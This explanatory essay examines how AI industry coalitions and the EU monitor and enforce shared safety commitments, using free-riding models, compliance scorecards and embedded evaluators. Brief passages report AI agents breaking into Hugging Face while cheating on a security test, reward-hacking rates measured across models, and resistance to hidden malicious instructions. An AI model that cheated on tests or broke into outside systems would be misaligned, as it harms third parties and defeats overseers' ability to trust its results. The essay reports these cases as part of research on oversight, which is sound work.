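# How consistently industry coalitions and regional bodies enforce shared safety commitments

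## Who makes shared safety commitments and who can enforce them

A shared safety commitment is a safety promise that several companies or states make together, in the same words. AI developers have made a number of them since 2023, including promises to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and let outside auditors check their controls. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law required anyone to sign and the signatories agreed on no penalty for a breach. If one company breaks a shared promise, who notices, and what happens next?

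How well a shared safety commitment can be enforced depends largely on what kind of group makes it. A coalition is a group of companies that has adopted a shared commitment, with or without a standing organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by six large AI developers, is a coalition with a director and a budget. The companies that signed a list of commitments to the White House in 2023 are also a coalition, though nobody set up an organisation to oversee the list. A regional body is an organisation of neighbouring states that oversees rules its members share. The European Union is the most important regional body for AI, and unlike a coalition, it can fine a company without the company's consent.

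Enforcement needs monitoring, which means collecting evidence on whether members keep the commitment. This is hard because members rarely defy a commitment openly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists less obvious ways to fall short: a company can claim to take part and do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify. Enforcement also needs sanctions, meaning any penalty that someone imposes for a breach, from a private warning to expulsion or a fine. A drop in share price after an accident hurts the company but isn't a sanction in this sense, because nobody chose it as a response to the breach.

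Free-riding means enjoying the benefits of a joint effort without bearing its costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies promise the same safety testing. Testing costs each company 10 a year, and every company that tests adds 3 to the standing of each of the six, itself included, because customers and legislators trust the industry a little more. If all six test, each ends up with 6 × 3 − 10 = 8. If one quietly stops, it gets 5 × 3 = 15, while the other five fall to 5. If all six stop, each gets nothing. If testing costs a company *c* and brings each member a benefit of *b*, a company gains *c* − *b* by breaking the promise (7 here), whatever the others do.

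A sanction *S* imposed with probability *p* cancels that gain only if *pS* is greater than *c* − *b*. In the example, the sanction has to exceed 14 if the chance of detection and punishment is one in two, and 70 if it is one in ten. Credibility is the degree to which members and outsiders expect someone to detect and punish a breach, so it is roughly their estimate of *p*. The calculation leaves out a lot, including that companies deal with each other for years and that a company that skips its tests may be the one that has the accident. But it does show why a severe penalty does little if nobody expects it to be used.

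### What counts as consistent enforcement

Consistent enforcement means treating similar breaches alike, whoever commits them and whenever they occur. Suppose a coalition's members have promised to finish a set of tests before releasing a model. Two companies that skip the same test must get the same response, even if one of them pays a large part of the coalition's budget or rents computing power to half the others. That response must also be the same this year as it was two years ago. The coalition may tighten or relax its rules, but it has to announce the change and then apply it to everyone from that date.

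Enforcement should also be proportionate to the harm. A company that releases a model without any testing should not receive the same letter as one that files its test results a week late. Proportion is the hardest of the three lines to check because harms are difficult to compare, and with AI the harm is often a risk that may never come about. A reckless release that happens to hurt nobody can later look like a minor lapse.

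A coalition can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. If it expelled every member that committed any lapse, it would treat members alike and stay consistent over time, but the penalty would be far out of proportion to minor lapses. Consistency is worth having only where some enforcement exists. A coalition that never punishes anyone also treats all its members alike every year, but the probability of punishment, *p*, is zero for all of them, and the commitment depends on goodwill alone.

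Selective sanctioning means punishing some members and sparing others for reasons unrelated to the breach, such as size or influence. In the example above, suppose the penalty is 20, and the coalition punishes small members for half of their breaches and its largest member for one in ten. A small member expects to lose 10 and gain 7 by cheating, so it keeps testing. The largest member expects to lose only 2 for the same gain, so it cheats.

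A coalition can treat members unequally without being selective. It has good reason to be more lenient when the evidence is weaker, because punishing on a guess will eventually punish an innocent member, and when the harm was smaller, because penalties should be proportionate. Leniency also makes sense when a company finds its own lapse, reports it and fixes it within days. That company has already done much of what a sanction is meant to bring about, and a heavy penalty would teach other members to keep quiet about their lapses. A record of earlier breaches can justify a harsher response. A sanction is selective if changing only the company's name, with the facts of the breach held fixed, would change the response.

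Weak evidence and prompt repair are easy to abuse as excuses for not penalizing a member. Evidence is usually weaker against a company that discloses less, and a company with a large security staff finds it easier to fix problems promptly. A coalition that accepts both excuses in good faith may therefore still spare its richest and most secretive members more often than the rest. To guard against this, a coalition can investigate even when the evidence is weak, and withhold only the penalty. It can also record why each case ended as it did, so that someone can compare the cases later.

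### Why companies promise together

Many companies promise safety testing on their own. One reason to do it jointly is that AI developers share a reputation. Most customers and legislators cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and after a serious accident at one company they may turn on the whole industry. A common standard protects careful developers from being blamed for careless ones. Coalition members therefore want breaches to stop, but expelling a member publicly would show that the industry has a problem, so they may prefer to warn the offender privately.

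Companies also make these commitments in the hope of avoiding regulation, or at least shaping it. Governments have offered this bargain fairly openly. According to Wang and colleagues, the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. After six companies signed a further accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

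The suspicion that industry groups exist to soften the law dates back to the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, when an interviewee told Fortune (2023) that policymakers, not the industry group, had to make sure its input did not lead to lax rules. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. A signed document doesn't reveal a company's motives, but a coalition that wants to hold off a statute needs to appear to keep its promise, which takes less monitoring than actually keeping it.

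Assurance is the reason that depends most on real enforcement. Many companies might pay for safety if they knew their rivals were paying too. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) describes how intense commercial pressure on the leading AI developers creates a risk of a race to the bottom on safety. Joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce that risk. In the example, each company wants to know that the other five are still spending their 10. Evidence of the spending would show this, which a signature alone does not, and the prospect of a penalty would help.

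Competition law makes it harder for companies to enforce shared safety commitments against each other. Felstead argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from safety cooperation such as joint testing and information sharing, even where it would clearly do good. Joint punishment looks even more likely to draw scrutiny, because antitrust authorities have long been suspicious of rivals who band together to shut out a competitor, whatever the reason given.

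### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing the leading AI developers have to a standing coalition on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its executive director named all six companies as members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (written version in Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), so the membership stood at six as of that date. The Forum's home page still showed only the original four in August 2026, but it appears to be out of date.

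The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions a company must meet to join. The company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, defined as general-purpose models that outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence of a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", and of support for safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to take part in the Forum's work and to fund its safety efforts for at least three years.

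These conditions are fairly demanding for an industry group, but they serve as an entry test. A company has to show that its review process could delay a release, without promising that it ever will, and the page has no provision for checking again after admission. Wang and colleagues found that the Forum's six members were also the six highest scorers on the 2023 White House commitments. Admitting companies with good safety records would explain this result at least as well as disciplining members would.

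According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, an executive director leads the organisation, an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it, and members' fees fund it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. It lists one board member from each of the six companies, mostly people who run policy, public affairs or responsible AI there. If this board heard a complaint about a member, an employee of the accused company would hold one of the six seats, unless a conflict-of-interest rule required that person to step aside.

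The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned to bring in outsiders. *Our purpose*, the Forum's founding text, promised a charter and an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board that would inform the Forum's work, but by September 2026 the page mentioned only the director and the operating board. An advisory board could not have punished anyone, but its members, with no product to protect, could have asked awkward questions.

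The Forum's most concrete shared commitment is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and, at that stage, open only to members. It covers vulnerabilities in frontier models (such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks.

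Members do seem to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies outside it. This is the Forum's own account, with no outside check. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, citing Bloomberg, describes three members using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train cheap copies on their models' outputs. In that case the members were monitoring outsiders and protecting their own revenue.

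The agreement is poorly suited to helping companies monitor one another, and this seems deliberate. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company may use the information it receives only for purposes in nine categories, including threat detection, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. None of the nine covers a complaint against the company that supplied the information. The Forum says it keeps such channels separate from enforcement because sharing depends on trust, and the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear that their disclosures will lead to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

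This argument is serious because a company that has just found a flaw in its own safeguards is the best source of information about it, and it will hesitate to tell five rivals if they can use the news to punish it. The Forum therefore leaves formal incident reports to government bodies, under separate rules with precise definitions. But where no government has taken on the monitoring, nobody checks the members' promises to one another. A coalition could also set up its own separate channels for confidential warnings and complaints, but the Forum has published no plan to do so.

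The Forum also hasn't published any procedure for complaints, suspension or expulsion. There is none in the membership conditions, on the governance page, or among the issue briefs, technical reports and announcements listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* through the end of July 2026. The Forum's bylaws or the private text of the agreement may well include a way to remove a member, as such documents often do. An unpublished procedure could still deter members who know about it, but it can't do much for credibility with outsiders, who can't tell whether the Forum has ever used it or whether it would treat Google as it would treat a smaller member.

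### The main AI commitments compared

Shared safety commitments are also made outside the Forum. Governments convened the signatories of the best-known ones, and the arrangements for checking compliance and punishing violations vary considerably.

| Instrument | Signatories | Monitor | Possible sanction | Who may impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, in three rounds to July 2024 | None | None specified | Nobody |
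| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at launch | None independent; companies report on themselves | None specified | Nobody |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Individual developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | EU AI Office | Fines for breaches of the AI Act | European Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | None specified | Nobody under the accord |

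Only the EU code has an authority with legal powers behind it. Those powers come from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, rather than from companies signing the code.

The lists of signatories overlap but do not match, which complicates enforcement from the start. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and signed both White House documents. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the 2026 accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed it but are not Forum members. If Microsoft and Meta both failed to hire an external auditor for their models, only Meta would have broken the accord. The wording can also differ between versions of the same commitments. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, whereas the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own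 best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore release a model that only the September version covers.

The 2026 accord is the most specific of the American documents about who should check compliance, but each company sets up its own checkers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by the end of that month, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI. An auditor that finds a failure will report it to that company's board, which will decide what to do about it. The published terms don't require the six boards to share findings with one another.

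Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, which could lead to sanctions from outside the accord. The agency enforces existing law, so it can punish companies only for deceiving or harming consumers. A company that breaks a promise to its fellow signatories without doing either may face no penalty from the agency.

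## How a breach is detected and shown

Nobody can fairly punish a company for breaking a shared safety commitment until someone shows that it did. The wording must make clear what a company has to do. Someone must then turn that wording into a test that a company can pass or fail, and collect evidence of what the company did. A judge, meaning any person or body whose decision the members accept, compares the evidence with the test and, if the company failed, issues a finding that it broke a particular clause. If any of these steps is missing, critics can still accuse the company, but it can reply that it reads the commitment differently, and nobody can settle the argument.

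Disputes over whether a signatory has breached a commitment often start with its wording. In the 2023 White House commitments, signatories "commit generally to" several good causes, including "protecting children". Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories against the text, gave Meta the point for this clause because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A critic could cite the encryption as a breach and Meta could cite the partnerships as compliance, and the text gives no way to decide between them. Probably only deliberate harm would clearly break such a clause.

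Another clause commits companies "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Anyone can read a programme's rules and check whether they cover AI systems. Adobe had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator, and passed. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence of compliance but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. The clause doesn't specify what a company with no bounty programme must do. Even so, one email to Salesforce would probably settle whether it had kept this promise, which isn't possible for a question like whether Meta protects children.

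### The 2023 White House commitments, scored

The White House appointed no one to judge compliance, so the closest thing to a formal assessment came from university researchers. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

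The researchers attributed much of the initial disagreement to ambiguous wording. An accused company would have good grounds for an appeal if two careful people with the same documents disagreed about a quarter of the questions. The team also refined its criteria as it worked, which is reasonable in research but would be unfair in a disciplinary case, since no company could have known in 2023 what would count as a pass.

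OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it signed only in July 2024 and had five months to publish anything. The average was 53% (other versions of the paper give 52% or 54%). Every company had reported what its model could do, which also helps promote the model. None had met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

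According to the paper's abstract, companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The results section gives the average as 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies at zero but the tables give full marks. Palantir's three yes-or-no scores change the industry average by six points.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is much weaker than a proven breach. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Some zeros also reflect commitments that barely apply to the company, such as protecting model weights at a firm that develops few models. Full scores can be equally uninformative. Anthropic,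 for example, received by default all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models.

The sixth commitment is the exception because it was a promise to publish. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. For the other eleven, the missing document comes close to being the breach itself. A company could still answer that the clause requires it to publish only what it can responsibly disclose, or that its model was not powerful enough to be covered, and nobody had the job of deciding whether such an answer was valid.

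Frontier Model Forum members scored 74.4% on average, and the other ten companies scored 40.7%. The Forum's entry test may explain much of that gap, but the scoring also widens it slightly. Two of the 30 indicators gave companies credit for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Members earned that credit largely because they belonged to the Forum, which can explain up to 7 of the 34 percentage points.

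The Forum's members were also among the first to sign. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Forum members by the time of the scoring. Those seven averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Inflection, the one early signatory outside the Forum, scored only 36.7%, though one company is weak evidence. Membership may have helped, since the Forum published technical reports intended partly to make such commitments easier to keep. Testing this would require scores from before and after a company joined, but the researchers scored each company only once.

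### Later scorecards

Those scores describe the end of 2024, several generations of models ago. The most regular scorecard since then is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and an optional company survey. The scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

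| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. It also shows that a company can avoid a breach by rewriting a promise before it starts to bind. No judge will then find that the company broke the promise, and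 only people who kept the old text will notice the change.

The experts behind the index graded companies against their own view of responsible conduct, which goes well beyond anything the companies signed, so an F doesn't mean a company was found to have breached a commitment. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also don't certify how safely a given model performs, because they combine technical risk with governance and transparency.

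Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models' behaviour directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the first results from Gray Swan's tracker, launched in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single letter grade for Google would not show how much its results varied across models and tests.

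Behavioural tests have a big advantage for consistent enforcement, because a company can't improve its results by publishing less. But outsiders can run them only on models they can access, so the tests miss whatever happens before release. No shared commitment sets a maximum rate of reward hacking either, so a company whose model cheats more than half the time may still have kept every promise it made.

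### Where other evidence comes from

Scorecards mostly reorganize information that companies have already published. The other sources of evidence reveal more about what happens inside companies, and they differ in who pays for them and who can read the results.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Anything the company knows about itself | Whatever the company leaves out | The company | The public, in the company's words |
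| Public scorecards | Published policies and results, side by side | Unpublished conduct | Universities, non-profits, volunteers | The public |
| Whistleblowers | Decisions and arguments inside the company | Anything outside one person's job | The whistleblower, sometimes with a job | Regulators, journalists, evaluators |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | Breaches that did no visible harm | Usually the company | Authorities, victims, sometimes the public |
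| Outside auditors | Models and documents the company hands over | Whatever the contract excludes | Often the company | The company, and the public if the contract allows |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal systems, talks with staff | Off-limits material, and what a small team can't get to | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The company, then the public after any redactions |

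Most of the evidence still comes from self-reports. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing remains inside the companies that develop the models. Companies also tend to rate themselves generously. For example, Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues refused to count this, because publishing material is different from sharing sensitive information with those who need it.

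Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks shows the limits of self-reporting. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason, Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. A self-report is more credible when lying in it is already illegal, so a coalition could ask members to put their compliance claims in documents of that kind.

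Whistleblowers can report what a company would rather leave out, but they can lose their jobs for it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who, according to a spokesperson, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, so the evaluators will probably hear less.

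Incident reports cover events that are hard to deny. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details. So the evidence can be thin even when the incident is famous and the company lets investigators in. Incident reports also miss breaches that cause no incident, such as when a company skips its safety tests and nothing goes wrong.

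The American chemical industry eventually required its members to hire auditors, but outside auditors usually examine what a company chooses to give them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Researchers also told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a model behaves outside the test setting. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An auditor under such a contract may know of a breach but be unable to publish the evidence.

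Rivals can also check each other, since they have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how the two companies tested each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. Each found weaknesses in the other's models, and Anthropic reported signs of "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse. But both companies agreed to the tests, and neither was judging whether the other had kept its commitments.

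### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed closer monitoring in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every leading AI developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

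Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It expects each company to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation capacity. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore does not meet a condition that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

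The arrangement with METR looks stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

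Evaluators had to negotiate for publication rights. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Both companies rejected parts of that account. Anthropic's other partners still have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

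OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research groups as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, as a critic complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships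 over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and concludes that the programme plausibly meets the White House accord but falls short of what Altman pledged. This seems right. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four assignments concern how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards would catch bad behaviour, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its commitments, which is the job Amodei put first.

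Embedded evaluation had therefore begun at two companies by the end of November 2026, with real access at one and partial access at the other, but it is very small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and set the terms. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing embedded evaluators into legislation, which could at least stop a company from dismissing them.

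### The company that discloses most

A coalition can treat every proven breach alike and still enforce its rules unequally, because breaches at some companies are much easier to prove. The probability *p* that a breach is punished is the chance *d* that it comes to light multiplied by the chance *q* that the coalition punishes a breach it knows about. Under selective sanctioning, *q* varies between companies, whereas here only *d* does.

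In the testing example, a company gains 7 by skipping its tests. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the coalition punishes 80% of the breaches it learns about, whoever commits them. An open company whose breaches are discovered 60% of the time expects to lose 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6, so it keeps testing. A secretive company whose breaches are discovered 10% of the time expects to lose only 1.6, so it cheats. The open company can also work out that it would gain from cheating if it published less and its chance of discovery fell below about 44%.

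The numbers are invented, but critics do seem to find the most to cite at the more open companies. The four companies criticized for weakening their pause pledges are the four highest-ranked in the Future of Life Institute's index. A company that never published such a pledge can't be criticized for weakening it. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Wherever that count came from, a company that logs its failures thoroughly gives a prosecutor more incidents to cite, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed.

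Scorecards instead require the company to show that it complied. A company that publishes nothing gets a zero from Wang and colleagues, but a coalition that must prove a breach before imposing a sanction will probably never punish that company. Low grades may embarrass a company that wants a reputation for safety, but they probably matter less to one that doesn't.

The most direct remedy is to make disclosure part of the commitment, with the same questions and deadline for every member. A missing answer is then a breach that anyone can see. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, for example that signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they have done about each promise. Companies can still lie in such a report, so the coalition would also need to check some of the answers, equally thoroughly at every company.

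Embedded evaluation doesn't yet meet that standard. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the scope of its assessment is narrower than METR proposed. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic, readers won't know whether Anthropic has more problems or METR could see more of them.

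## Why coalitions punish some members and not others

Once someone has shown that a member broke a shared commitment, the coalition still has to decide whether to do anything about it. Punishment is costly. The offender may leave and take its fees and its good name with it. It may also sue, or retaliate against whoever pushed for the penalty. A coalition that weighs these costs will punish when

*V* > *xL* + *K*

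where *V* is the value of upholding the rule, *x* is the chance that the punished member leaves, *L* is what its membership is worth to the others, and *K* is the expected cost of lawsuits and retaliation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that upholding the rule is worth 5, the chance that a punished member leaves is 0.3, and *K* is zero. If the coalition would lose 4 from a small member's exit and 40 from a large member's, the expected loss from punishment is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the small member and 0.3 × 40 = 12 for the large one. The coalition therefore punishes the small member and spares the large one for the same breach, even if nobody on the board dislikes the former or favours the latter.

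The large member escapes punishment as long as the others see more than a one-in-eight chance that it will leave (5 ÷ 40 = 0.125). It therefore has a reason to hint at leaving even if it doesn't plan to. Legal costs make the coalition treat members more equally, but only by making it less willing to punish. If *K* is 4, punishing the small member costs 5.2, so the coalition spares both.

*V* may be higher for a large member, because outsiders watch that member more closely. But in the example, *V* would have to more than double to change the decision. Much of *V* also comes slowly, as other members improve their behaviour, while losing a member reduces the next year's budget.

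The coalition can also choose a penalty that no member would leave over. Expulsion makes exit certain, so expelling the small member means a loss of 4, which is still worth accepting, while expelling the large one means a loss of 40. A private warning risks almost no loss. A coalition that followed this calculation would expel small offenders and privately warn large ones, and it could truthfully say that it had responded to every breach. Each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would be a large loss, so the same calculation predicts little visible punishment for any of them.

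### Waiting for another member to act

So far we have treated the coalition as a single decision-maker, but its members are companies with separate interests. Every member wants someone to punish the breach, but each would prefer that another member take on the burden. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which members free-ride on enforcement as well as on the safety work it is meant to protect.

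Suppose each of five innocent members gains 1 if the rule is upheld, but whichever one files the complaint loses 2. A complaint would leave the group better off by 3 but the filer worse off by 1, so all five wait. The filer's loss can be concrete, since a developer that accuses Amazon, Google or Microsoft may be accusing the company that rents it computing power.

People in laboratory experiments often punish anyway. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies in which players paid to punish strangers, apparently because free-riding made them angry. In one of those studies, players punished just as readily when they knew that others had already punished the same person, but they punished less as punishing became more expensive. Company lawyers deciding whether to file a complaint against a business partner are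 probably moved less by anger and more by the expense.

### Individual, majority and unanimous decisions

In their own experiment, van Miltenburg and colleagues varied how many people had to agree on a punishment. They put 184 students in Utrecht into groups of four and reshuffled the groups every round. Each player received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common account. The account multiplied its contents by 1.6 and split the total equally among the group, so each contributed point returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend 2 points to take 6 from another player.

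In some sessions, every punishment took effect. In others, a punishment took effect only if at least two of the target's three fellow players chose it, or only if all three did. A proposal without enough support cost nothing, and nobody else learned of it.

Without punishment, contributions sank almost to zero. In the study's statistical model, which allows for the many players who gave nothing or everything, contributions were about 14 points higher than without punishment when individuals decided alone, 10 points higher under majority rule and 6 points higher under unanimity. Players were about equally willing to punish under all three rules, but the voting rules blocked many of their attempts. When somebody wanted to punish a player, the punishment failed 58% of the time under majority rule, for lack of a second vote, and 81% of the time under unanimity.

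Voting also blocked most punishments of players who had contributed at least as much as the rest of the group on average. These made up a quarter of all the punishments that players chose, and majority rule stopped 91% of them and unanimity 98%. The researchers had expected majority rule to do best for this reason, but such misuse was too rare in their sessions to do much damage. Joint decisions worked better than individual ones in an earlier experiment by Casari and Luini, in which two of four players had to agree on punishing a fifth. Players in that experiment misused individual punishment more than those in the later study.

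The ranking of the three rules is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The experiment had only twelve sessions, and the differences between the rules are not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis, which accounts for players in the same session influencing one another.

When a coalition's board is made up of its members, the chance of punishment depends heavily on how many votes are required. Suppose five companies judge a sixth, and each independently votes to punish with a probability of 0.6. The chance of punishment is 68% if three votes are enough, but 8% if all five are required. If the accused company also votes, opposes its own punishment, and the rule requires four votes out of six, the chance is 34%.

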